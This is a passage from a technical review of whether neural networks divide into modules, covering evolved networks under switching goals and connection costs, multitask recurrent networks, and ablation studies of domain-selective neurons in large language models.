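The model depends on giving each goal too few examples to determine the matrix. Goal 1 supplies only one example, and permanently adding goal 2's example would also lead to the modular solution. Kashtan and colleagues deliberately used few examples because a logic goal can also have many solutions. But a fixed logic goal specifies the right answer for all 16 inputs. Switching must therefore help the logic circuits in some way other than supplying missing examples, so the model only partly explains them.

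### Switching goals and mixing tasks

When the goals switch very quickly, the matrix evolves as if selection acted on the average of the two fitness functions, so a fixed mixture of the two goals would have the same effect. This works because one matrix can satisfy both goals, which Kashtan and colleagues list as a limitation of their linear model. In the retina task, an image with an object only on the left requires the answer "no" under the AND goal and "yes" under the OR goal. No network can give both answers to the same image without a cue, so the goals have to alternate.

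Disjoint tasks don't create this conflict, because each picture or sound has one right answer throughout training. A network can learn all the answers and then stop changing. Under switching goals, the network has to keep changing its connections, and modules help by keeping each change small.

Switching between AND and OR produced a left part and a right part, both needed for either goal, rather than one part for AND and another for OR. The 2005 result is therefore evidence that a recurring subproblem can get its own module, not that each task gets one.

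We can also give each task its own input in the linear model. If (1, 0) must become (1, 0) and (0, 1) must become (0, 1), the only exact solution is the modular matrix, and no switching between goals is needed. But the matrix connects inputs directly to outputs, so the two tasks have no hidden units to share, and we can't conclude from this example whether a network with a hidden layer would separate them.

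### Charging for connections

Nerve fibres take material to build and energy to run, and longer ones delay signals. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) tested whether such costs could produce modules when the goal never changed.

The experiments used the retina task with the AND goal. Each half of the image had its own four pixels and its own set of patterns that counted as objects, and the networks had to answer correctly for all 256 possible images. In one set of runs, selection depended only on the share of correct answers. In the other, it also favoured networks with a lower connection cost, which was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. This cost counted in selection only a quarter of the time, so performance mattered more. Each set had 50 runs, and each run evolved 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations.

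| Result | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity score Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Runs in which left and right inputs fell into different groups | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with one unit that solved the left half and another that solved the right | 0% | 39% |

Separate inputs alone did not produce modules in this experiment. The left and right pixels never ended up in different groups unless the experiment penalized connections, even though the problem divides cleanly into two halves until the last step. Even with the penalty, 44% of the runs failed to separate them.

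This happens because modular and non-modular networks can perform equally well. Clune and colleagues searched for the best network at every combination of modularity and connection cost, and found perfect networks throughout the range. But among the perfect networks with lower connection costs, modularity rose as cost fell. Selecting for low connection cost therefore pushed the population toward modules, while selecting for performance alone did not.

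Several controls support this explanation. A second objective that rewarded a random number did not have the same effect as the connection cost. Networks also did not become sparse or modular when mutations were ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one. Penalizing the number of connections worked about as well as penalizing their length. Shuffling the positions of the inputs also worked about as well, with a Q of 0.35, so the result doesn't depend on the left pixels lying next to each other.

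However, the connection cost also raised Q, though by less, on a task with no separate parts. In that task, the networks had to report whether any four pixels were on, which requires all eight inputs. Some of the increase from 0.18 to 0.42 may therefore come from sparser wiring in general. The split between left and right inputs is better evidence of separate parts, and the units that solve one half are better still, but none of these measures is an ablation test.

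The retina task also differs from disjoint tasks because both halves of the image arrive together and the network has to combine them into one answer. Another experiment by Clune and colleagues removed the need for a combined answer by having networks solve five XOR problems at once, each with its own inputs and output. The networks formed separate modules in nearly every run with a connection cost, but almost never without one.

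Disjoint inputs would probably weaken selection against stray connections even further. As in the earlier two-task network, activity that leaks between tasks is harmful only if both outputs are scored on every input.

Penalizing the number of connections would not necessarily separate disjoint tasks either. The two tasks in that network need four connections in total, whether they share a unit or each use their own. Penalizing the length of connections would favour separate units if the two sets of inputs were far apart, because a shared unit would need long connections to at least one set.

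The effect of penalizing connections also depends on the form of the penalty. In the linear model of Kashtan and colleagues, the penalty worked against modules because it was based on squared weights, which made it smaller for two weights of ½ than for a single weight of 1. Clune and colleagues penalized each connection regardless of its strength, so the penalty was smaller for one strong connection than for two weak ones. Weight decay resembles the first penalty, and sparsity penalties are closer to the second.

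### Do modules help with new goals?

Clune and colleagues also tested whether modules make a network easier to adapt. They took networks that solved the AND task perfectly and changed the goal to OR. Networks that had evolved with a connection cost needed a median of 3 generations to solve the new task, compared with 65 for those that had evolved without one. When the goal changed from OR to AND, the medians were 12 and 222.5. The first group kept evolving with the connection cost after the change, so modules may not account for the whole difference.

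This supports Kashtan and Alon's explanation of why switching goals favours modules, but it also suggests that modules can appear before switching starts. Clune and colleagues propose that connection costs create the first modules and that selection for adaptability then strengthens them. When they combined switching goals with a connection cost, modularity rose higher than with either alone. Switching alone matched the effect of the connection cost only when the goals changed fast enough.

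### Specialisation in a constant environment

A third account needs neither switching goals nor a charge for connections. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010), in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, simulated networks of ten genes that switch one another on and off. Each gene is either active (+1) or inactive (−1). Its next state is active if the sum

Σ a_ij · s_j

is positive, and inactive otherwise. Here s_j is the state of gene j, and a_ij is 1 if gene j activates gene i, −1 if it represses it, and 0 if the two are not connected.

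For 500 generations, selection favoured networks that settled into one pattern of active and inactive genes, pattern I. For the next 1,500, it favoured networks that could settle into either pattern I or a new pattern II, depending on their starting state. Five genes had the same state in both patterns and five had opposite states. An organism faces a similar demand when one set of genes has to build two kinds of limb.

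Modularity rose in most of the 200 populations, in one example from Q = 0.18 to Q = 0.39. It did not rise when selection continued to favour only pattern I. A third pattern, which divided the genes into smaller groups that changed together, raised modularity further.

Espinosa-Soto and Wagner attribute the modules to interference. A gene whose state has to differ between the patterns disturbs any connected gene that has to stay constant. Selection removes such connections, leaving one group of constant genes and another of changing genes. This modularity lasted for at least 10,000 more generations without any change in the goal, whereas the modules in the linear model fade once the goals stop switching.

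This experiment comes closer to block-structured data than the other two. Each test began from a copy of pattern I or pattern II in which each gene had a 15% chance of being flipped. The two patterns thus acted as two tasks with nearly disjoint starting states, and both counted in every generation. The networks formed one module for what the patterns had in common and another for what differed, rather than one for each pattern, so both modules took part in both tasks. Separate outputs might change this, since here every gene had to end up in the right state for both patterns.

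When the two patterns differed in every gene, modularity did not rise, but the model makes that case unusually easy. If every gene changes state, every sum changes sign, so a network that holds pattern I steady will also hold the opposite pattern steady unless some sum is exactly zero. The second task then requires almost nothing new. Because these tasks are opposite rather than unrelated, we can conclude little from this result about whether unrelated tasks produce modules.

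Evidence from living things does not settle which account is right. Bacteria in changing environments tend to have more modular metabolic networks than bacteria in stable ones, as Kashtan and Alon's account predicts. But Espinosa-Soto and Wagner point out that bacteria in changing environments also have to produce different patterns of gene activity in different environments, which is what Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's own account requires. They also doubt that switching goals can explain the genes that divide a fly's body into segments, since the demands on those segments are unlikely to fluctuate in this way. The causes may also act together. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (2019) adds another possible cause, noise in the process that turns genes into a network.

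### A failed replication

In 2022, a small team tried to repeat the 2005 retina experiment but got non-modular networks under both fixed and switching goals. Changing the mutation rate, population size or selection method did not make the networks modular. The team called this result tentative because it had used a simpler method of choosing parents than Kashtan and Alon's and had not yet tried the logic circuits.

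The researchers considered two explanations. Their program might have been unable to find modular solutions, or switching repeatedly between the same two goals might have favoured networks fine-tuned to that switch. A non-modular network could happen to turn AND into OR with a single mutation, and modules would then offer no advantage. They would help mainly with changes the population had not encountered before.

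The results of Clune and colleagues count against the second explanation as a general rule, because switching goals did raise modularity in their version of the retina task. They also make it hard to dismiss the 2005 result as an error. The failed attempt still matters, since an effect that disappears under a simpler selection method is a weak basis for predictions about gradient descent. Adding a connection cost to the program used in the failed attempt could help tell the explanations apart. If the networks still formed no modules, the program would probably be the cause.

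The team also tried to define a modular change of goals, which earlier work had mostly left to intuition. Under this definition, a change from goal 1 to goal 2 is modular if there are two networks, one good at each goal, whose weights are identical except within a single module. The AND and OR goals qualify because only the part that joins the two halves has to differ.

But if the network is large, a change between almost any two goals counts as modular under this definition. Suppose either goal needs only 10% of the weights. Both solutions can use the same 10% and leave the other 90% unused and identical, so the change counts as modular even if the goals have nothing in common. Leaving unused weights out of the comparison might fix this, but it would require a good test of which weights are unused. The definition also requires only that suitable networks exist, and evolution or training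 may not find them.

### Random goals and gradient descent

If repeated switches encourage fine-tuning, using a new goal each time should prevent it. The team proposed drawing goals at random from a large set with the same subgoals, so that the same goal rarely or never recurs. A reader of the proposal tried this with a network trained on pairs of handwritten digits placed side by side.

One version of the network always had to output the sum of the two digits, x + y. The other had to output ax + by, where a and b were random nonzero whole numbers between −8 and 8. These numbers changed every ten passes through the training data, and the network did not receive them as inputs. Both versions trained for 100 passes, and for the last ten the second version also had to output the plain sum.

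To measure separation, the reader kept one digit fixed, replaced the other and compared the network's activity before and after, v and w:

|v − w| / √(|v|·|w|)

If each digit has its own part of the network, replacing one digit should not change activity in the other digit's part, which keeps the score low. Over about four runs of each version, the score averaged about 0.68 with the fixed goal and 0.55 with changing goals, roughly 20% lower. In one or two further runs with changing goals, the network failed to learn the task at all.

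The drop suggests that changing goals can affect a network trained by gradient descent, but it does not necessarily mean that the network became more modular. Units that are strongly active for every image would also lower the score, because they lengthen both v and w without adding to the difference between them. A more direct test would be to remove candidate parts and check whether the network still recognised each digit. Every image also contained both digits, so the experiment does not address tasks whose inputs arrive separately.

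## Do small networks trained on several tasks divide into parts?

Gradient descent has sometimes produced separate parts without a penalty on connections or a change of goal. Simulated evolution rarely did so without one of these. In the experiments below, networks much smaller than a language model learned between two and twenty tasks. Many divided into parts, but the parts often corresponded to steps that several tasks share, such as remembering a direction, and only sometimes to whole tasks.

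### Faces and objects

In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (2022), Dobs, Martinez and colleagues trained one image-recognition network to name the person in photographs of faces and the object in other photographs. The two tasks use almost entirely different images, but both kinds of image enter the network through the same pixels, so no input weight is reserved for either task before training.

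The network is convolutional, so its units are grouped into filters, each of which detects the same pattern at every position in the image. Miao and Dobs (2025) ablated the network in *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*. For each task, they found the 20% of filters in the last convolutional layer whose removal harmed that task most, and switched them off together.

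| Task | Possible answers | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy without the task's own filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 1,714 | 92.5% | 30.5% |
| Objects | 423 | 52.3% | 21.2% |

Guessing would succeed less than once in 400 attempts on either task, so the remaining filters still contribute substantially to performance. Ablation confirmed that the network had developed separate sets of filters for faces and objects, rather than relying on the same few filters for both tasks, which could also cause losses like these.

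The division was clearest in the last convolutional layer. In the calculation for pictures and sounds with separate input coordinates, by contrast, the pressure to separate came in the early layers and could disappear in the last one. The results probably differ because the two tasks here share the same pixels. Early filters for edges and textures are useful for both tasks, so the network can separate the tasks only once it has features that distinguish a face from a teapot.

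Miao and Dobs then trained the damaged network further. Accuracy on faces returned to its old level or rose above it, even when the face filters stayed off throughout. When both sets of filters stayed off, retraining on both tasks restored performance on both, with at least 60% of the layer's filters still working. The original network therefore had more filters in this layer than it needed, so a shortage did not force the two tasks to share them.

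When Miao and Dobs ablated the filters only at the start of retraining, so that the filters could recover, object recognition largely returned to its original filters. Face recognition returned to its own more reliably when the network relearned both tasks at once. Miao and Dobs did not look for new face filters in the networks whose old ones stayed off, so those networks may have divided again in different places or recovered without dividing.

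### One set of stimuli, twenty instructions

Most experiments with more than two tasks use the same stimuli for all of them and add a cue to indicate the task. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) built on a 2019 experiment in which Yang and colleagues trained single recurrent networks on 20 related tasks. Each network received directions around a circle through two channels, and one extra input per task indicated which task to perform. The tasks included pointing toward a stimulus, pointing the opposite way, waiting before answering, and deciding which of two stimuli was stronger.

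The 2019 experiment measured how much each unit's activity varied across stimuli in each task. In a typical network, the 256 units fell into about 15 clusters, each active in its own subset of the tasks. Ablating a cluster mostly harmed performance on the tasks in its subset. One cluster served the family of tasks that required pointing in the direction opposite the stimulus. Another was used both to compare two stimuli and to remember the strength of one during a delay. The clusters had formed around processes shared between tasks, and a single task could use several clusters.

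The network came closest to dividing by task on two tasks that presented stimuli in two channels, where the cue determined which channel was relevant. Some units worked mainly in the first task, some mainly in the second and some equally in both. Without the first group, the network failed the first task but still performed the others. Without the shared group, it did worse on every task that required a decision between stimuli. The groups stayed separate because each task's cue silenced the other task's group through strong negative weights.

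The result for two channels fits two descriptions. The network may have one module per task plus a common part, or it may have what Jarvis and colleagues found in a ReLU network with several contexts, which developed units that serve all the contexts and units that serve all but one. With only two contexts, a unit that serves all but one serves exactly one, so telling the descriptions apart would require a task with three or more channels.

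The type of unit had the largest effect on whether clusters appeared. Yang and colleagues trained networks with all 256 combinations of four types of unit, two architectures, two kinds of starting weights, four strengths of a sparsity penalty on weights, and four strengths of a sparsity penalty on activity. Among the networks that learned every task, over 80% of those with ReLU or softplus units had more than five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh or rectified tanh units had two, the lowest number the method could return. The penalties, architecture and starting weights made much less difference.

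Driscoll and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Activity that would otherwise disturb another computation has to be perpendicular to it, and if units cannot go below zero and the loss penalises activity, the perpendicular directions with the lowest penalty are the individual units. They found similar clusters in tanh networks, but spread over combinations of units, which agrees with the subspace modules that Saha and colleagues found. However, rectified tanh units cannot go below zero either, yet networks with them resembled tanh networks in the 2019 count. Unlike a ReLU, a rectified tanh unit levels off when its input is large, so a floor at zero may not be enough.

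The order of training also affected how much the networks divided. The 2019 networks were trained on all tasks in random alternation. When the researchers instead trained networks on one task after another, and protected the weights that were important for earlier tasks, most units ended up serving both of the two-channel tasks. Recordings from monkeys that had learned similar tasks looked more like these mixed networks than the divided ones.

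### What the tasks share

To find out what a cluster does, Driscoll and colleagues looked for fixed points, patterns of activity that a recurrent network stays in once it reaches them. A ring of fixed points can store a direction, since each position on the ring stands for one direction. The researchers call such a structure, together with the activity around it, a dynamical motif.

They first trained networks on two memory tasks, which required pointing either toward a remembered stimulus or in the opposite direction. While the stimulus was on, activity moved to a different fixed point for each task. After the stimulus ended, both tasks used a single ring, which stored the direction of the answer. To check that it was the same ring, the researchers changed the cue from one task to the other in 20 small steps and tracked the fixed points, which moved smoothly without appearing or vanishing.

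Networks nearly ten times as large, trained without noise, also shared motifs, so a shortage of units probably doesn't explain this sharing. *The Neural Race Reduction* suggests that networks share pathways because shared pathways learn faster, however many units are free.

In networks trained on 15 tasks, tasks shared a motif when they required the same computation. Two tasks that required sorting directions into categories used the same pair of fixed points to remember the category. Tasks that required remembering an exact direction used a common ring. A few tasks required a computation unlike any other, such as responding immediately in the opposite direction, and each of these had its own motif. All 15 tasks had the same kinds of input except for the cue, so the inputs cannot explain these differences.

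The method is better at finding sharing than at ruling it out, because even when the fixed points jump as the cue changes, a different route between the two cues might connect them smoothly. The researchers also tested the clusters by ablation. Switching off one cluster harmed performance only on tasks with a delayed response and barely moved the fixed points of the stimulus period.

The motifs also worked in new combinations. The researchers trained a network on two tasks, one that required pointing the opposite way after a delay and another that required remembering a direction. They then froze its existing weights and added a cue for a new task that required both skills, training only the 256 weights that connected the cue to the network's units. The network learned the new task about as fast as one that had already been trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks that had never been trained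 to point the opposite way learned it slowly or failed.

*A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes a similar pattern in 20 networks trained on five choice tasks. While the cue was on, four of the tasks used largely overlapping subspaces. The fifth task, which required memory because it presented its options in sequence, used a subspace almost perpendicular to the others.

These results suggest that disjoint tasks may share parts if they need the same computation, even when their inputs differ, and that tasks with the same inputs may separate if they need different computations. Extending the results to disjoint tasks is tentative, because a network can send two cued tasks through one ring without first translating their inputs, whereas a picture and a sound would need translating. When Csordás and colleagues gave two addition tasks their own inputs and outputs, the network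 learned addition twice.

### How rich the input is

In *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks* (2024), Johnston and Fusi trained networks to treat the same stimuli differently in different contexts. They found groups of specialised units only when the input was low-dimensional, meaning that a few numbers described it. The wiring did not separate these groups in advance.

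A small example suggests why. Suppose x, y and a cue c are each 1 or −1, and the network must output x when c is 1 and y when c is −1. If the input is just these three numbers, no weighted sum of them gives the right answer. The best one, (x + y)/2, works only when x and y happen to agree. But four ReLU units can solve the task:

answer = ½ · [ReLU(x + c) − ReLU(−x + c) + ReLU(y − c) − ReLU(−y − c)]

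When c is −1, the first two units output zero for every x, and when c is 1, the last two units do. The cue turns off half of the units in each context, as it did in the two-channel tasks, so each context has its own module.

Now suppose the network receives eight inputs, one for each combination of x, y and c, and exactly one of them is on. A single weight per input can store the right answer, so the hidden layer no longer has to switch anything off, and there is no longer a reason for modules to form. Real high-dimensional inputs fall somewhere between these cases.

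In *When and why modular representations emerge* (2026), Johnston and Fusi extend the claim from context-dependent tasks to complex behaviour more generally. Some of their networks divided only into perpendicular subspaces of the whole population's activity, not into groups of units. They also found that modular networks quickly learned new contexts related to the old ones but were slower than non-modular networks to learn unrelated ones.

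The condition applies only indirectly to pictures and sounds. A picture is high-dimensional, which by this account should make modules less likely. But the modules in the example exist because the network must treat the same input in opposite ways in two contexts. Disjoint tasks rarely require this, since each input has only one answer.

### Independent functions side by side

A network can also receive several problems at once, each with its own input and output. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* trains networks with three hidden layers of 32 units on four such problems. Each network receives four independent numbers between −2 and 2 and has to apply a different curved function to each. It could do this with four separate channels from input to output, but it could also mix the numbers in its early layers and unmix them later.

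Ordinary training produced the mixed kind. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* reports no modules in networks without noise, and none when the researchers added noise of constant size to every unit. Four clear groups of units appeared when the noise grew with a unit's activity. Adding noise to the units of a single hidden layer raises the expected squared error by

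σ² · Σ w_jk² · |h_k|^α

where w_jk is the weight from hidden unit k to output j, h_k is the unit's activity, σ sets the strength of the noise and α sets how it grows. With constant noise, α is 0 and the activity drops out of the formula. What remains is weight decay on the outgoing weights, which costs the same whether the network mixes the channels or keeps them apart. With α at 1 or 2, a unit with strong activity and large outgoing weights becomes expensive.

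All combinations of the four numbers occur in these data, and Dorrell and colleagues predict separate units in this case if the loss penalises activity. The experiment's results match that prediction. They also suggest that the penalty causes the separation, since separate inputs, separate outputs and unrelated functions were not enough without it. A linear network formed no groups even with noise that grew in proportion to activity, so the units' activation function matters too.

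These results are based on clusters in the weights between layers, and no ablation test checked them. All four input numbers were also always present. If the inputs never appeared together, stray connections would do less harm, so plain training would be unlikely to produce cleaner channels.

### Two groups with a few connections between them

Béna and Goodman divided the network into two recurrent groups before training and varied how strongly the groups were connected. Each group received its own handwritten digit. The network had to name one group's digit if both digits were odd or both were even, and the other group's digit otherwise. Each group could therefore recognise its own digit and send the other group a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd.

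Measuring specialisation in such a network is harder than it sounds. A new readout trained on all of a group's units can name the digits very well even if the group's recurrent weights are random and untrained, because so much of the raw image survives in the activity. Béna and Goodman therefore passed each group's output through only five units and retrained the readout from those. They then compared a group's score on its own digit with its score on the other one:

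specialisation = (own − other) / (own + other)

A group that identified its own digit 90% of the time and the other digit 10% of the time (chance level) would score 0.8, while one that identified both equally well would score zero.

This score began to rise only below 1% of the possible connections. Even at 1%, the groups had 100 connections in each direction to carry a one-bit message. Nothing in training discouraged them from using the spare capacity, and they used it to share work. A third measure, based on learned weight masks, rose earlier but stayed low until the connections were cut to about 11%.

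In their later experiments, Béna and Goodman varied the size of the groups and the wiring of the inputs. When each group received only its own digit, specialisation depended mainly on the number of connections between the groups. When both groups received both digits, specialisation was much weaker and depended mainly on group size, appearing once a group was too small to recognise both digits by itself.

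This can be reconciled with the theory of superposition, in which a shortage of units leads tasks to share them, because the shortage here was of a different kind. One group was too small for both tasks, but the two groups together were large enough, so dividing the work solved the problem. In superposition the whole layer is too small, so dividing the work would not help.

### A penalty that removes weights

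Béna and Goodman imposed sparse connections from outside, whereas Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, used a penalty to determine which weights to remove. Their networks had three hidden layers of 300 ReLU units. They received two seven-digit binary numbers, a and b, and had to compute five results from each pair: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). Each result had its own outputs, but all five used the same inputs, so the experiment tests the effect of sparsity and provides no direct evidence about disjoint tasks.

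The researchers switched off one weight at a time and recorded how much each rule's output changed. A score, M, measures how strongly the weights' importance is concentrated on single rules. Without a penalty, the median M after training was 0.28 in the first block of hidden weights, 0.38 in the second and 0.28 in the deepest. A moderate L1 penalty (the sum of absolute values) raised the deepest block's median M to 0.48, and a penalty five times as strong raised it to 0.88. Doubling the stronger penalty did not raise it further. The first block stayed weakly specialised throughout.

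L2, the penalty behind weight decay, had much less effect at the same strength. It left larger sets of weights for each rule, and the importance of weights in the deeper blocks was less concentrated. A penalty based on the square roots of the weights, which pushes small weights to zero harder than L1 does, worked about as well as L1. Shi and colleagues suggest that early layers stay shared because computing any of the rules requires similar features of a and b, and that the penalty can separate the rules only after later layers have made their requirements distinct.

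They also kept only the most important quarter of the weights for one rule and switched off the rest. The network mostly kept its accuracy on that rule and did worse on the others. The drop on the other rules is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test included the output weights. A weight that leads to the output for b² cannot affect the answer for a + b, so it is never among the weights kept for addition. Keeping only those weights disconnects every other output, so the other rules would fail even if all five shared every hidden weight. M is better evidence because it covers the hidden blocks separately.

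The researchers also tested the extracted parts in combination. They ran the weights for addition to get a + b, then passed a and the sum to the weights for multiplication. With the stronger penalties, this matched or beat the full network's accuracy on a(a + b) without retraining. It also worked without a penalty, but it needed much larger sets of weights.

The effect of L1 is hard to reconcile with the results from the 2019 recurrent networks, where a sparsity penalty on weights hardly changed the number of clusters. The two experiments differ in architecture, tasks and the strength of the penalty. They also measure different things, since weights can specialise while the units they connect still serve several tasks.

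### Smaller networks and growing ones

Wu and Gu (2024), in *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network*, used the same family of 20 tasks to test whether learning more tasks makes a network more modular. They measured Q from the recurrent weights. The number of tasks made no clear difference to Q in networks of 64 or 32 units. In networks of 25 or 16 units, which struggled to learn the tasks, Q was higher with more tasks.

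They also compared networks of 84 units wired in two ways. Some began with no recurrent connections and gained ten after every 500 training batches until they had 800. Others had all 800 from the start. The networks that gained connections during training ended up more modular, whether the new connections were random or more likely to link nearby units.

According to Shi and colleagues, Wu and colleagues (2026) have since linked modularity in multi-task recurrent networks to the same factors: the demands of the tasks, the network's capacity and the growth of connections. They also found that keeping the modular pattern of connections while resetting the weights of trained networks helped the networks relearn, especially when capacity was limited.

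Q measures only whether the wiring has groups. Wu and Gu suggest that these groups let a small network reuse its circuits across tasks. If so, they would be parts for shared steps, like the clusters in the larger networks. Without ablation, we can't tell from their result whether a group serves one task or ten.

### Has anyone varied only the overlap?

None of these researchers kept two tasks fixed and changed only how far their inputs overlap. Béna and Goodman came closest by varying how strongly the two digits were correlated while keeping the network and the task unchanged. They found that a high correlation prevented specialisation. But both digits were present on every trial, so the tasks were not disjoint even when the digits were uncorrelated. Replacing one set of digits with letters strengthened specialisation, though it also changed what one of the groups had to learn.

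Dorrell and colleagues removed combinations of values from otherwise identical data, but both variables still had a value in every example. Csordás and colleagues studied additions with separate inputs and a pair of operations with shared inputs. Those experiments also differed in their outputs and operations, so the inputs may not explain the difference in results. Dobs and colleagues used faces and objects, which barely overlap, but they had no other pair of tasks to compare with this one.

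A direct test could give each of two tasks 100 directions in the input and vary how many the tasks share, from all to none. The rules, the outputs, the number of examples and the size of the network would stay fixed. Researchers would then ablate each task's units and compare the damage with that from ablating random groups of units. Running the test both with the resting task's output scored and with it ignored would also check the two-task calculation's prediction that this choice matters.

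Blending the input coordinates would not be a substitute. If the blend is a rotation and the starting weights come from a normal distribution, plain gradient descent produces the same range of hidden activity with or without it, because the first layer's weights start and learn in rotated form. This is still true with weight decay, since a rotation doesn't change the sum of the squared weights. It is not true with an L1 sparsity penalty, because the sum of the weights' absolute values depends on the coordinates. Separate input coordinates may therefore matter much more when a network is trained with L1 than with weight decay.

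## Do large language models use separate neurons for separate domains?

Training a large language model many times, with different amounts of overlap between its tasks, would cost too much, so researchers have mostly examined finished models. Two groups have reached apparently opposite conclusions. Armstrong and colleagues found separate units for different languages but not for different academic subjects, and concluded that modules form only where the training data use different tokens. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas, Fedorenko and de Varda found largely separate units for grammar, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, although most of their tasks were in English.

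Both groups studied transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The neurons the groups studied are the hidden units of the feed-forward layers.

### Units that favour one language

Armstrong and colleagues ran three models on text from four domains and recorded each unit's average activity in each domain, ignoring its sign. If M_d is a unit's average activity in domain d, its selectivity share for that domain is

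share_d = M_d / (M₁ + M₂ + M₃ + M₄)

A unit that is equally active in all four domains has a share of 25% in each. A unit with average activities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 has a share of 60% in the first domain, which is the threshold the researchers used for a strong preference.

For academic subjects, the domains were quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. No unit passed the threshold, and at least 99% of units in every model had no share above 38.8%. When the domains were English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, 1.14% of units passed in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.65% in Llama-3.2-3B and 0.84% in Mistral-7B. (The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.)

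The researchers then ablated the 2% of units with the highest shares for one domain by setting their activity to zero. They left out the 0.1% of units that were most active overall, because removing those harms everything. For languages and code, they measured the damage as the rise in the model's prediction loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. They subtracted the damage caused by ablating the same number of random units. The results form a damage matrix, a larger version of the motion-and-colour table. If the domains had separate modules, all the large numbers would be on the diagonal.

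| Model | Average damage in the matching domain | Average damage in the other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.82 | −0.012 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.19 | −0.060 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.37 | 0.006 |

The most extreme case was Chinese in Mistral-7B. Ablating its Chinese units raised the loss by 8.58 on Chinese text and by 0.013 on English text. The rise of 8.58 means that the correct Chinese token was typically about 5,000 times less probable than after random ablation. These matrices show clear double dissociations.

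Armstrong and colleagues also point out that the sets for different languages hardly overlap, but this is weak evidence of modules. A unit's shares add up to 100%, so a high share in one domain leaves little for the others. The sets for academic subjects, where the researchers found no modules, overlapped just as little in five of six pairs.

The Spanish and Chinese units were mostly in the last few layers, where the model converts its result into a choice of token. Ablating the Chinese units may therefore remove the model's ability to write Chinese but not its ability to understand it. If the damaged model continued a Chinese sentence correctly but in English, its loss on the Chinese text would rise just as sharply as if it had stopped understanding Chinese.

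Based on the two-task calculation, we also expect separation near the output, because any probability the model gives to Chinese characters in an English sentence raises its loss, just as leaked activity did in that calculation.

### Code units and mathematics

The same ablations had an unexpected effect on school mathematics problems written in English. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved.

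| Units ablated | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Ablating the code units lowered scores on English word problems by 16 to 24 points more than ablating random units, and in every model it did more harm than ablating the English units. Units that look like a module for code therefore also support a skill used in solving these problems. The solutions contain digits and operators, as code does, but the result still shows that units chosen by the type of text can also matter for other text.

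The researchers used only 150 problems and one random set of units per model. Random ablation apparently improved Qwen's score by more than five points, so differences of that size may be noise. The effect of the code units is too large and consistent to be noise. The ten-point drop after ablating Llama's Chinese units is harder to interpret. Armstrong and colleagues attribute it to Chinese mathematics in Llama's training data, but they assumed what the data contained and did not measure it.

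### Units that matter for one kind of reasoning

Han and colleagues selected units by their effect on the answer. They used six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and 46 tasks, each made of pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". They scored each unit by

attribution = (z_original − z_alternative) × g

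where the two z values are the unit's activity on the two versions, and g is how strongly the model's preference for the original answer would change if the unit's activity rose. Suppose a unit's activity is 0.9 for "keys" and 0.1 for "key", and g is 2. Its attribution is 1.6. A unit with an activity of 5 on both versions scores zero, however active it is.

The researchers took the 0.1% of units with the highest scores for one task (1,311 to 2,523 units, depending on the model) and ablated them while the model performed a different task. They replaced each unit's activity with what it would have been on the other version of the question, rather than setting it to zero.

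| Domain of the ablated units | Number of tasks | Points lost on other tasks in the domain | Points lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| Average over all pairs of tasks | 46 | 25.9 | 2.5 |

Formal reasoning dominates the average of 25.9 because it contains 380 of the 580 within-domain task pairs. Some of its tasks are also very similar, such as adding two numbers and adding three. If the four domains were weighted equally, the average within-domain loss would be about 19 points. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between the two columns could be due to chance.

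The separation also applies mainly to the most important units. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating the top 5% of units instead of the top 0.1% lowered scores by 43 points within a domain and 17 points across domains. So each task has a few units that the others barely use, and many more that it shares with them.

Han and colleagues grouped the 46 tasks automatically by the units they shared and compared the groups with the four domains. The match scored 0.78 on an index where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Grouping the tasks by the words in their questions scored only 0.12, and grouping them by the overall meaning of the questions scored 0.39. Similar wording in the questions therefore does not explain why tasks in the same domain share units. However, these comparisons left out the answers, and the researchers measured attribution just before the answer, where units that help to write digits could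 matter to many arithmetic tasks.

GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, showed only weak separation in the same analysis, and nearly all of it came from the language tasks. GPT-2 could do those tasks but failed at the three kinds of reasoning. The separation in the larger models is therefore unlikely to come from the test questions alone.

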